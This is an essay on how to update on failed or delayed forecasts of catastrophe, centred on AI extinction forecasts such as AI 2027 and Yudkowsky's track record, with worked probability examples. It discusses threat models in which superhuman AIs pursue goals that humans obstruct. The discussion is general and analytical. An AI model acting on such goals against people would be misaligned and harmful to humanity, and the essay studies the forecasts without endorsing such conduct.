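The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has begun to check its AI 2027 scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace the scenario described for 2025. The main ways of combining the categories of predictions gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average over single predictions gave 75%, but the group considered this a worse guide and led with the less flattering number. If progress kept to 65% of the described pace, the events the scenario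 sets in 2027 would take place between late 2027 and the middle of 2029.

One failed prediction was about how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that the scenario's starting estimate was too high because METR had not yet published its study showing that AI tools slowed programmers down. By the end of 2025, the speed-up was about what the project had thought it was at the start of the year. The mistake was partly about where AI stood in early 2025, and a forecaster can make that kind of mistake while being right about how fast AI is changing.

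The authors have also changed their dates in both directions. FutureSearch, a company whose forecasters made their own versions of the scenario's models and expected slower progress, reports that the authors moved towards its view during 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier again in early 2026. Even when they published, the authors' medians, the years by which they thought AI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later than 2027. Readers sometimes mistook 2027 for the median. The AI Futures Project has since explained that the single most likely year can come well before the median, because AI could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier.

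Grading a scenario's dated predictions is the most direct answer to Barnett's complaint, and few people on any side of the AI debate have opened their views to such thorough grading. But the grades can't help us choose between the scenario's two endings, because the two versions are identical until they split.

### A search that found almost no disagreement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025 Kapoor met Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini at a workshop. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

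*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which both sides agree. They think AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved the problem of giving AIs the right goals, and that today's AIs must not control critical systems. They also think AIs may soon beat experts on most existing tests, yet still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. Both sides would call AI a normal technology until it becomes "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, nothing would be normal.

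The two sides disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. *AI 2027* predicts that AI progress will speed up enormously once AI automates AI research, and that this will more likely than not happen within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least fifty years. They also hope to manage badly behaved AIs by means other than fixing their goals, but *AI 2027* predicts that those means will fail once AIs become superhuman.

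In their joint statement in Asterisk, an online magazine, both sides expected that AIs in early 2029 would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. A year after publication, Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the work, so it may not count as independent discovery, but it is further than most readers of the statement would have thought likely by 2026. When both sides are surprised, the evidence favours whichever was surprised less. That is probably the *AI 2027* side, which agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not come before 2029. We can't say how strongly the evidence favours that side, because neither side gave the claim a probability.

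According to a comment under *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This crux has a date, but people could argue for years about what counts as "fairly general". To learn something from it, the two sides would need to agree in advance on a list of errands and how many the assistant may get wrong.

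### When the path fails

Suppose someone believes in an ending and describes a path to it, and events then take another course. How much this should lower belief in the ending depends on two numbers. Let s be the probability of the path if the ending is coming, and t the probability of the same path if it isn't. When the path fails,

new odds on the ending = old odds × (1 − s) / (1 − t)

For somebody who began at 50%, this gives:

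| Chance of the path if the ending is coming (s) | Chance of the path if it isn't (t) | Belief in the ending after the path fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 47% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 62% |

In the first three rows, the path could lead only to that ending. Its failure greatly lowers the ending's probability if the path was the main way there, but barely lowers it if the path was one of many. The fourth row resembles the shared part of *AI 2027* for a reader who thinks that part is as likely to end well as badly. In the last row, the path's failure makes the ending more likely, as it would if the path was a careful, gradual one that usually turned out well.

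A predicted path hasn't failed just because it is late, but the delay can still matter. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a reliable way to give AIs good goals. A two-year delay would give them almost a 10% chance of finding one in the extra time, which would lower a 50% probability of catastrophe to about 45%. People who think no such method is within reach would lower the probability less.

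Pessimists can fairly say that their case is only slightly weaker when one detailed story, such as the tale of Sable, turns out wrong. But they should say roughly how large s is before the outcome is known, because people are tempted to treat a path as essential until it fails and then call it incidental.

A very specific path can also happen, which multiplies the odds by s/t, the ratio of the chances the two views gave it. If pessimists gave a path a 1% chance and optimists 0.1%, the odds on the pessimists' view would fall by less than 1% if it didn't happen, but rise tenfold if it did.

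## What it shows that the catastrophe has not happened yet

More than eighty years have passed without the nuclear war that many people expected. How much this should reassure someone depends on how likely they thought war was in any given year.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is a constant h, the probability of n years without one is (1 − h)^n, the same formula that gave a radioactive atom's chance of survival. At 1% a year, the probability of 80 years without a nuclear war is 45%, so that outcome would be unsurprising. At 5% a year, it is under 2%. The last column below assumes even starting odds between each theory and a rival theory that nuclear war can never happen.

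| Yearly hazard | Probability of 80 quiet years | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 48% |
| 1% | 45% | 31% |
| 2% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Eighty years without nuclear war nearly refute the claim that war was imminent, but they are very weak evidence against a prediction of about one war in a thousand years. The remaining risk can also be substantial. Someone who began with even odds on the theory that the risk is 1% a year would have put the chance of nuclear war within 80 years at 28%. After 80 years of peace, that person should still put the chance of war in the next 80 at 17%.

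A count of wars leaves out near misses, so it can make a dangerous period look safe. In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with humanity extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under a single government. An article in UnHerd, a British online magazine, lists possible reasons why he was wrong, and the most disturbing is that he was almost right. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If there had been ten such incidents, each with a 10% chance of starting a war, the chance that none of them would start one would have been 35%.

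### When the counting starts

We can't learn about a danger from the years before it could have begun. Until August 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so the peace of the late 1940s is no evidence of how often two nuclear powers will fight each other.

The same applies to AI if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the danger begins only when a machine becomes able to defeat humanity. MIRI has been warning about AI for about twenty years, but humanity's survival so far doesn't count against its warnings.

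This defence works only if people can tell when the condition has been met. Suppose that in 2020 somebody thought a machine good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would also be able to defeat humanity. Such machines have existed since July 2025, so every month since then without a catastrophe has been evidence against her view. She may reply that the real threshold is higher. That could be true, but she would be changing the threshold after the fact, and her theory should lose some credibility, just as it would if she had postponed a predicted date.

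### What it costs to move a date

In December 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that if the nuclear arms race continued and more countries joined it, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty. The race continued, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, but by the end of 1970 there had been no nuclear explosion outside a test. The closest calls included two crashes of American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Ordinary explosives inside some of the bombs blew up and scattered plutonium.

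Suppose Snow's "certainty" meant a 99% chance of an explosion before the deadline, and a rival theory implied a 10% chance. By the formula for a path that fails, the decade without an explosion should then have cut the odds on Snow's theory to 0.01/0.9, or a ninetieth, of what they were. If Snow had put the chance at 30%, the odds would have fallen by only about a fifth.

In 1970 Snow could reasonably have said that the yearly risk was lower than he had thought and that the bombs would go off by 1980, but he would have had to start from the reduced odds. People who announce a new date often expect listeners to judge it afresh, as if they had learned nothing from the old one. If a forecaster is 99% sure of three successive ten-year deadlines and is wrong each time, the odds fall by a factor of 90 each time, or more than 700,000 in all.

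A delay can also be only weak evidence against a theory. For example, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for powerful AI mostly because it changed its mind about how fast AI was improving. Someone who thinks powerful AI would probably kill everyone can learn that building it will take five years longer without learning anything about what it would do.

People who give public warnings also tend to mention earlier dates than the ones they think most likely. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong, one contributor explained that they concentrated on early dates because governments may have time to make sensible decisions if AI arrives late, but if it arrives soon, people have to influence those decisions now. The contributor also expected that if the early dates pass quietly, many people will remember them as confident predictions and argue bitterly about who said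 what. The remedy is to publish probabilities for several dates, so that people can calculate how much a quiet year counts against the forecast instead of arguing about it.

### False alarms about something that happens eventually

Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a patient who wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. His doctor warns him that nobody knows whether it is safe, but he takes it and feels fine. She gives the same warning at 250 milligrams and again at 500, and both times he is fine. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The story shows that the doctor's earlier warnings were not failed predictions, because she had said only that those doses might kill him.

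Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI. When California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the largest new models, some opponents said safety advocates had already been wrong about smaller ones. The advocates had supposedly worried about models trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, and nothing had happened. One of Alexander's readers asked who had predicted a disaster at those sizes, and another had no idea where to find such a prediction.

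The arithmetic supports Alexander when each warning concerns a small chance. He considers the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the West sent Ukraine more powerful arms. Suppose that under one theory each new kind of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and under another it has no chance. If someone starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, and three new kinds of weapon arrive without a nuclear attack, the probability they give the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

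Alexander accepts that some repeated warnings do discredit the person who gives them, such as those of his character Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. Suppose you put the chance at 0.00001% and Penny puts it at 90%. If you consider the two of you equally likely to be right, your estimate should start at about 45%. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, it should fall to 0.09%. Alexander thinks her case also differs from the doctor's because the risk from a drug grows with the dose until it is poisonous, while nothing makes a dictatorship steadily more likely with each election until it is certain.

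His readers' best objection is that this difference assumes what the two sides are arguing about. Everybody knows that enough of any drug will kill, so the doctor is sure to be right in the end. But if someone wrongly believed that a disaster was bound to happen eventually, Alexander's rule alone would never give them a reason to change their mind, however many times the disaster failed to happen.

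Suppose someone tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, hides a ball in one of a hundred boxes chosen at random. You open the boxes one at a time.

| Empty boxes opened | Chance that there is a ball at all | Chance that it is in the next box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 33% | 0.67% |
| 90 | 9.1% | 0.91% |

Each time a box turns out to be empty, it becomes less likely that any of the remaining boxes holds a ball, but slightly more likely that the next one does. So after each harmless dose, the doctor can be right to worry more about the next one, while her patient is also right to think it less likely that the drug is deadly at any dose he might take.

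Alexander claims only that it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, for instance if it still couldn't hack important systems in the year 2500. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is already strong evidence for this. But many things can be dangerous without killing everyone, and extinction isn't bound to happen at some level of technology the way poisoning is bound to happen at some dose. The example with the boxes is a better model for extinction, and we don't know how many boxes there are or whether today's AIs are among them. The harmlessness of models of the present size should lower a pessimist's confidence only if she had thought there was some chance they would be deadly.

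### Other people's failed warnings

So far we have counted against each theory only the fact that the catastrophe it predicts has not happened yet. Many people also distrust predictions of catastrophe because other people's predictions of other catastrophes have failed.

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of a climate apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020 the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 were wrong, according to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the predictions included no mention of uncertainty about the date. On average, the 11 predictions made before 2000 put the disaster 22 years away, and the 68 made later put it 21 years away.

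A score of 0 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it looks. The predictions aren't independent, because some people, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles, made several. Some predictions gave a deadline for acting, not a date for the collapse. A warning that we have eight years left to prevent a collapse may still be true when the eight years are over. Rode and Fischbeck also point out that we can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast when it fails. Any list of such forecasts whose dates have passed would therefore contain only failures, however good the forecasters were.

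They also found that 81% of the scientists' forecasts mentioned uncertainty, compared with fewer than half of the others, and that forecasts that didn't mention it were easier to find online. So the predictions a person remembers, and judges climate science by, come largely from the people least qualified to speak for it.

The general argument has a simple form:

1. Past predictions of catastrophe have failed.
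2. The prediction that AI will kill everyone is a prediction of the same kind.
3. So it will probably fail too.

#### Whether the predictions failed

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) supports the first premise with a long list of things that people in the past century expected to end civilisation: bombing from the air, nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution and global warming. The article notes that such popular fears appeared only after the First World War, although machines had been changing people's lives for decades by then. It suggests that the demand for these stories may have causes other than the dangers themselves, but grants that each prediction still needs to be evaluated on its merits.

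Some of these people were partly right. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would be the main cause. War came within seven years, and bombers destroyed much of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo, but European civilisation survived. Baldwin was wrong about the ending, but a listener who ignored him because earlier predictions of doom had failed would have made a worse mistake than one who believed him.

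The first premise also depends on who chose the examples. Alexander has written about a popular version of the argument, that AI will be harmless because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be harmless. He found it hard to see how one case could prove anything. Needless panics are easy to find, but so are dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To learn anything from such cases, we would need to know which kind is more common. Alexander admitted that his own side argues the same way when it cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms the day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it.

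#### What a poor record implies

Suppose that 5 of every 100 new technologies lead to disaster, and that people sound the alarm about all 5 and about 60 of the 95 harmless ones. Then 60 of the 65 alarms, or 92%, are false. Hearing an alarm should still raise our probability of disaster from 5% to about 8%, because the 35 technologies that no one sounded an alarm about were all harmless.

If people sounded the alarm about every technology, an alarm wouldn't change the probability that a technology is dangerous, which would stay at 5%. It could fall below 5% only if people were more likely to raise the alarm about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones, and nobody has shown that they are. So a long list of failed warnings can be a good reason to ignore the next warning, but any reason to think the technology is safe has to come from what we know about the technology itself.

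Barnett's appeal to the history of technology avoids this problem because he counts technologies instead of warnings. None of those technologies has come close to wiping everyone out. This is a real base rate, but it applies to AI only if AI belongs in the same class as those technologies.

### Which cases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate a base rate. People can put the prediction about AI into several very different classes.

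The least flattering comparison for such theories is with prophecy. *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021), an opinion piece in South Africa's Daily Friend, cites a Wikipedia list of 53 predictions of the Second Coming, 48 of them for dates that have passed. Ryan Briggs has argued that fears about AI belong with such prophecies because both predict that a being of superhuman power will transform or end the world. He thinks the match is at least an exceptional coincidence. One reply, which he calls underrated, is that if the danger is real but too strange to describe, people will fall back on stories they already know. The resemblance would then lie only in how people talk about AI.

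Scientists' warnings about particular products and chemicals have a much better record than prophecies. A 2013 report by the European Environment Agency examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment, and found that only four clearly were. The others included real hazards and questions that were still open.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare AI with a new species. When people reached North America, they met large mammals that were stronger but less clever. Roughly 70% of those mammals' genera died out, though a changing climate probably contributed. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about a fifth of its large mammal genera.

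| Reference class | Record | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of the Second Coming | 48 dates passed, none correct | The prediction is almost certainly false |
| Dated predictions of climate apocalypse | 48 dates passed, none correct | It is probably false or exaggerated |
| Alleged false alarms about health and the environment | 4 clear false alarms in 88 cases | The danger deserves a serious investigation |
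| Important new technologies | None has wiped out humanity | AI is probably safe |
| Large North American mammals that met humans | About 70% of genera died out | People are in great danger |

The choice of reference class still matters when someone averages across classes. Suppose people have introduced a thousand important technologies without dying out, and someone infers that the next one has about a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. If she is 90% sure that AI belongs with technologies, and gives the other 10% to its belonging with new species, where she puts the risk at about 70%, her probability of extinction should be about 7%, nearly all of it from the class she considers unlikely.

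A reference class is useful when its members share whatever causes the outcome. Cars and electricity are safe for humanity mainly because they have no goals and people can switch them off. If future AIs are like that too, Barnett has the right class. Mammoths died out because hunters wanted meat and were good at getting it, so the comparison with species fits only if AIs will want things that people stand in the way of. Choosing between these classes therefore depends on what goals AIs will have, which the two sides already disagreed about. Base rates can't settle that disagreement, though they are a useful check on someone who claims to have no starting assumptions.

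The ancestors of the African mammals had time to adapt while humans were becoming better hunters. If AI improves gradually, as Barnett and colleagues expect, people may also have time to adapt, which would make even the comparison with species look less grim.

### Warnings that people heeded

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from the Sun's ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which eventually phased the gases out nearly everywhere. In a later NASA simulation in which use of the gases kept growing, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

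No such disaster has happened, but this should not count as a failed prediction. Palladium rightly includes the ozone layer among the problems that industry was able to solve, but industry solved it because chemists had raised the alarm and governments had passed laws.

Anyone whose prediction has failed can claim that people acted on the warning just in time, so we need a way to check the claim. For the ozone layer, scientists could measure the damage while it was happening and see it stop growing after the gases were banned. The claim is more doubtful for the "millennium bug". Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries that had made far less effort. The work surely prevented some failures, but this comparison suggests that the worst predictions had been exaggerated.

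Nuclear war is harder still to judge, because we can't compare our world with one in which nobody feared it. The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) describes research by the historian Matthew Connelly and his students on American forecasts during the Cold War. Many strategists wrongly thought communist ideology made a Soviet surprise attack nearly inevitable, and they were wrong about much else. Connelly and his students still consider the strategists' work invaluable, because imagining a nuclear war in detail taught people that it was unthinkable.

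If that is right, the 80 quiet years show how dangerous nuclear weapons are when people are frightened of them. Suppose the fear lowered the yearly hazard from 5% to 0.5%. Eighty quiet years would then have a probability of 67% and would not be surprising. But if people concluded from those years that the fear had been unnecessary and stopped being careful, the hazard would return to 5%.

The same thing may already be happening with AI, since some of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants became less worried once governments paid attention. If AI turns out well, pessimists will say their warnings helped, and optimists will say they were never needed. To tell who is right, someone would have to compare developers who took precautions with developers who didn't, as with the millennium bug, or find a danger that people had measured and then watched recede, as with the ozone layer.

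### Nobody is left to record an extinction

*Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* answers Briggs differently. If an earlier prediction that everyone would die had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Survivors will therefore always find that such predictions failed, even if the world is extremely dangerous.

The idea comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who applied it to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. Let P be the probability that a certain kind of disaster happens in some period, and Q the probability that humanity survives it if it does. Among the worlds that still have people in them at the end of the period, the proportion in which the disaster happened is

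PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of a disaster, P, is 50%, and the probability that people survive it, Q, is 10%. In half of all worlds there is no disaster, and in another 5% there is one and people survive. Of every 55 worlds with people left in them, only 5, or 9%, have a disaster in their past, although its real probability was 50%. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who rely on their own history may underestimate such a danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they infer that history should give us no confidence about disasters that nobody could survive.

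The anthropic shadow affects only risk estimates that are based on the Earth's own past. Astronomers can estimate how many black holes are nearby, so we don't need that record to know that the Earth is unlikely to hit one.

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. They thought not, because cosmic rays with far more energy than any collider could reach have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed anything but survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, avoid this problem by using evidence about when the Earth formed. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed rather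 late, about nine billion years after the big bang, so such disasters must be rare. They put the rate at less than one in a billion years.

#### The critics

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors find fewer disasters in their past than the real rate would suggest. But he denies that they should therefore raise their estimates of that rate, because their survival is itself evidence that it is low.

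A calculation shows how the two effects cancel out. Suppose people know they have a 10% chance of surviving each great eruption, and geologists find 2 eruptions in the past 22 periods, a frequency of about 9%. Ćirković and colleagues' argument implies that survivors should expect to find this frequency if the real rate is 50%. Is the real rate 50% or 9%?

- Surviving 22 periods is about 79,000 times more probable at the lower rate.
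- Given that people have survived, finding exactly 2 eruptions is about 15 times more probable at the higher rate.
- Together these favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1.

Splitting up the evidence like this is unnecessary. The probability of surviving two eruptions is 0.1 × 0.1 at either rate, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. That leaves the ordinary calculation for a coin that has landed heads twice in 22 tosses, which also gives 5,000 to 1. Thomas thinks that Ćirković and colleagues noticed the factor of 15 and neglected the factor of 79,000.

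A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* reached the same conclusion with an example. Suppose people each start with a blue tile and toss a biased coin hundreds of times, with some chance of painting the tile red after each head. Those whose tiles stay blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. But they should still estimate the bias by counting heads, because a tile is also more likely to stay blue if heads are rare. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends the simple estimate, but allows that the many clever people who accept the anthropic shadow may have seen something it has missed.

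The obvious reply is that a person with a red tile can look at it, while a dead person can't look at anything. Thomas answers with Jill, a Martian who has studied the Earth's history from a safe distance. Jill could have discovered that the Earth's people had died out, but Jack, who lives on Earth, could not. Yet they know the same facts about the eruptions, so it would be strange if Jill concluded that eruptions were rare and Jack did not. Their conclusions should depend on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

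This doesn't quite end the dispute, because philosophers disagree about what we can learn from being the particular people we are. Someone who imagines not knowing who she is, and then learns which person she is, might treat this as evidence that few people will ever live. Thomas prefers not to let ordinary reasoning about chance depend on such an exercise. His view seems more sensible, since otherwise we would have to know how a coin toss affects the future population before we could say that heads has a 50% chance.

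If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is reassuring about natural dangers. Our species is about 200,000 years old. If the yearly chance of extinction were 7 in 100,000, our surviving this long would be about a million times less probable than if it were 1 in 100 million. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall made this calculation in 2019 and were concerned that the shadow might distort it, but Thomas argues that it needs no correction. The calculation isn't reassuring about AI, because no superhuman machines existed during those years.

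The shadow could excuse very few of the failed warnings. Most of them predicted famine, poisoned rivers or the collapse of cities, which plenty of people would have survived to confirm. Even Russell's forecast, which included extinction, fails on what survivors could observe. His other two outcomes were barbarism and a world government, so if he had been right, anyone alive in 2000 should have been living under one or the other.

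## What a forecaster's track record can show

In 1984 Louis de Branges announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a problem about complex functions that had been open since 1916. He had previously announced important results that turned out to be wrong, so few of his colleagues wanted to work through his long manuscript. A group in Leningrad worked through it and found the proof correct. His record had been a good reason to expect another mistake, but it no longer mattered once others had checked the proof.

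A track record is the scored history of someone's earlier predictions. It can help people decide how far to believe something because that person believes it. It is a much poorer guide to whether the person's argument is sound, and people who can check the argument need the record less.

Suppose a newcomer would, on her own, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and then hears that an expert puts it at 95%. If she thinks there is an even chance that he can judge such things, her estimate should rise to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5% = 50%. If she then sees his record and lowers the chance that he can judge them to 20%, her estimate should fall to 23%.

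Another reader has studied the argument herself and gives the first four of its five premises a joint probability of 40%. She relies on the expert only for the fifth, that there will be no second try. He gives it 95%, and without him she would have given it 30%. When she hears about the same record, her probability of extinction drops from 25% to 17%, a fall of 8 points compared with the newcomer's 27.

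Even well-read people have some reason to care about a forecaster's record, because nobody can check all five premises of the argument about AI as thoroughly as the Leningrad group checked the proof. If a forecaster has several times been sure of an argument that later failed, readers who find his next argument of the same kind convincing should trust their own reaction a little less.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

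In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in a post about "death with dignity" that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI. Many readers were frightened, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel thought that some of them were relying on Yudkowsky's reputation more than on his reasons. Two months later Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, and argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

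Garfinkel's clearest example was nanotechnology. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that people would be able to build things atom by atom "no later than 2010", and thought it virtually certain that someone would misuse this power. Garfinkel understood this fear to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded.

The second example was that institute's own AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began to design a programming language called Flare for the job, and advertised it as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

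The third came from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a few programmers in a basement who have some deep insights and write an AI clever enough to improve its own code. Such an AI would need little computing power and would soon far surpass the rest of the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underestimating how much computing power and stored knowledge an AI would need.

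Garfinkel added two examples that he admitted were more open to dispute. The first was that Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's view, the argument for it still had large gaps. The second was Yudkowsky's reliance on "coherence arguments". If someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, a trader can charge them a little for each swap until they have no money left. The argument is that a very capable AI should avoid such traps, and so will act as if it were maximising some consistent measure of value. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this alone doesn't show that the AI will pursue dangerous goals.

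The claims have fared differently since:

| Claim | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably end in disaster | The date was wrong. The danger remains untested, because nobody can yet build whatever they like atom by atom |
| Yudkowsky's team would build a superhuman AI by about 2010 | Wrong |
| A small project could do it with little computing power | Wrong about every leading AI so far |
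| AI would pass from human level to far beyond it very suddenly | Doubtful, but still open |
| The arguments of the early 2010s justified about 50% | Unresolved |
| Coherence arguments show that AI will be dangerous | Still in dispute |

The second claim has failed most completely. MIRI now puts policy and communications ahead of technical research on AI's goals.

The third is less one-sided than it looks. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that a few dozen lines of code can describe a modern neural network, and that one general design has replaced many specialised ones, much as Yudkowsky expected. Hanson had expected AI to need many separate modules and had praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky was right that the code might be short, but he underestimated the computing power it would take. That was a serious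 mistake, because a project that needs enormous data centres is much easier for rivals to notice and for governments to control than one in a basement.

On the fourth claim, one of Yudkowsky's defenders summarised the positions by how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected weeks to months, Christiano a few years and Hanson decades. In mathematics, Understanding AI reported that Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, about sixteen months after the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025. This is only one field, but so far it fits Christiano's forecast best.

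#### What six selected failures can show

Garfinkel called his six examples from Yudkowsky's track record cherry-picked and wrote that a fuller review "would surely give a more positive impression". The sixth was that Yudkowsky had not acknowledged the other five. Garfinkel thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

A critic who looks through a hundred predictions can find six bad ones whether the forecaster was right 94 times or never. So we can use a selected list to refute the claim that somebody is almost always right, but not to estimate how often he is wrong. Garfinkel originally wanted to make a stronger claim, that Yudkowsky had followed some dramatic belief about technology with too much confidence at each stage of his career. He dropped this because he wasn't sure he could defend it. When he repeated a version of it in the later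 discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the two clearest failures came from the same very early stage of Yudkowsky's career.

Habryka also compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's school essays, since Yudkowsky was about twenty in 1999 and has long disowned what he wrote then. Garfinkel disagreed, arguing that few students who write a foolish essay about nuclear power go on to found an organisation because of it. He also argued that Yudkowsky believed then, much as he does now, that an emerging technology would very probably kill everyone soon.

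Whether Yudkowsky learned from the mistake matters more than how old he was. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, pointed to a series of essays, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", in which Yudkowsky examined his early errors at length. Garfinkel thought those essays mostly explained why Yudkowsky had been slow to worry about an AI's goals, not why his dates had been wrong. If so, Yudkowsky corrected the thinking that had made him too hopeful about AI but said much less about what had made him overconfident.

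Garfinkel later conceded that his essay had not done enough to support its conclusion. It showed that Yudkowsky had made confident mistakes, but didn't weigh them against the fact that he had thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone.

### Originality and calibration

Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb, but he also predicted that the Nazis would win the coming war. A commenter under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* compared Yudkowsky to Szilard, and thought that from about 2004 to 2014 nobody was better to listen to about the dangers of AI than him.

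Richard Ngo made a similar defence, arguing that most people have no embarrassing record on AI because they never made large claims about it. For somebody who works on an entirely new problem, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that many thoughtful people had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he considered much stronger evidence than the track record.

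Yudkowsky has had some successes. He was working on the danger from superhuman AI when hardly anyone else took it seriously, and much of the field that now studies it grew up around his writing. In 2007 MIRI's first blog post included proving the Riemann hypothesis among the things an AI might do, though without a date. Yudkowsky also won the Olympiad bet with Christiano. One supporter even counts his 1999 estimate that superintelligence would arrive in 2020 as a success, because most people at the time would have said much later or never. The supporter guessed that Yudkowsky must have given the years 2025 to 2030 about a 15% chance, and that his more sensible contemporaries would have said 1%. If superintelligence arrives in those years, those figures would give a likelihood ratio of 15 in his favour. But the supporter made up both figures more than twenty years later, so they can't be used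 to score Yudkowsky's forecast.

Some of the credit also belongs to other people. In December 1998 Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Nick Bostrom answered that a machine could be highly intelligent without wanting to act morally. Bostrom's point became a central premise of the case for doom, and Yudkowsky was initially wrong about it.

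Ngo's point that people who make bold predictions will get some wrong explains why we should forgive some failures, but it doesn't show that the successes came from good judgement. Someone who makes ten bold predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one right. If a thousand people do this, about 400 of them will have a success, and we will hear more about them than about the other 600.

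Garfinkel answered that being original is different from being calibrated. The first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. People who adopt an idea early may have done so before the evidence supported it, and they can become attached to it. He also gave the example of someone who in 2020 put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most people raised their estimates, but to nowhere near 50%. The person in his example had noticed a danger that others were neglecting, but was probably still far too confident.

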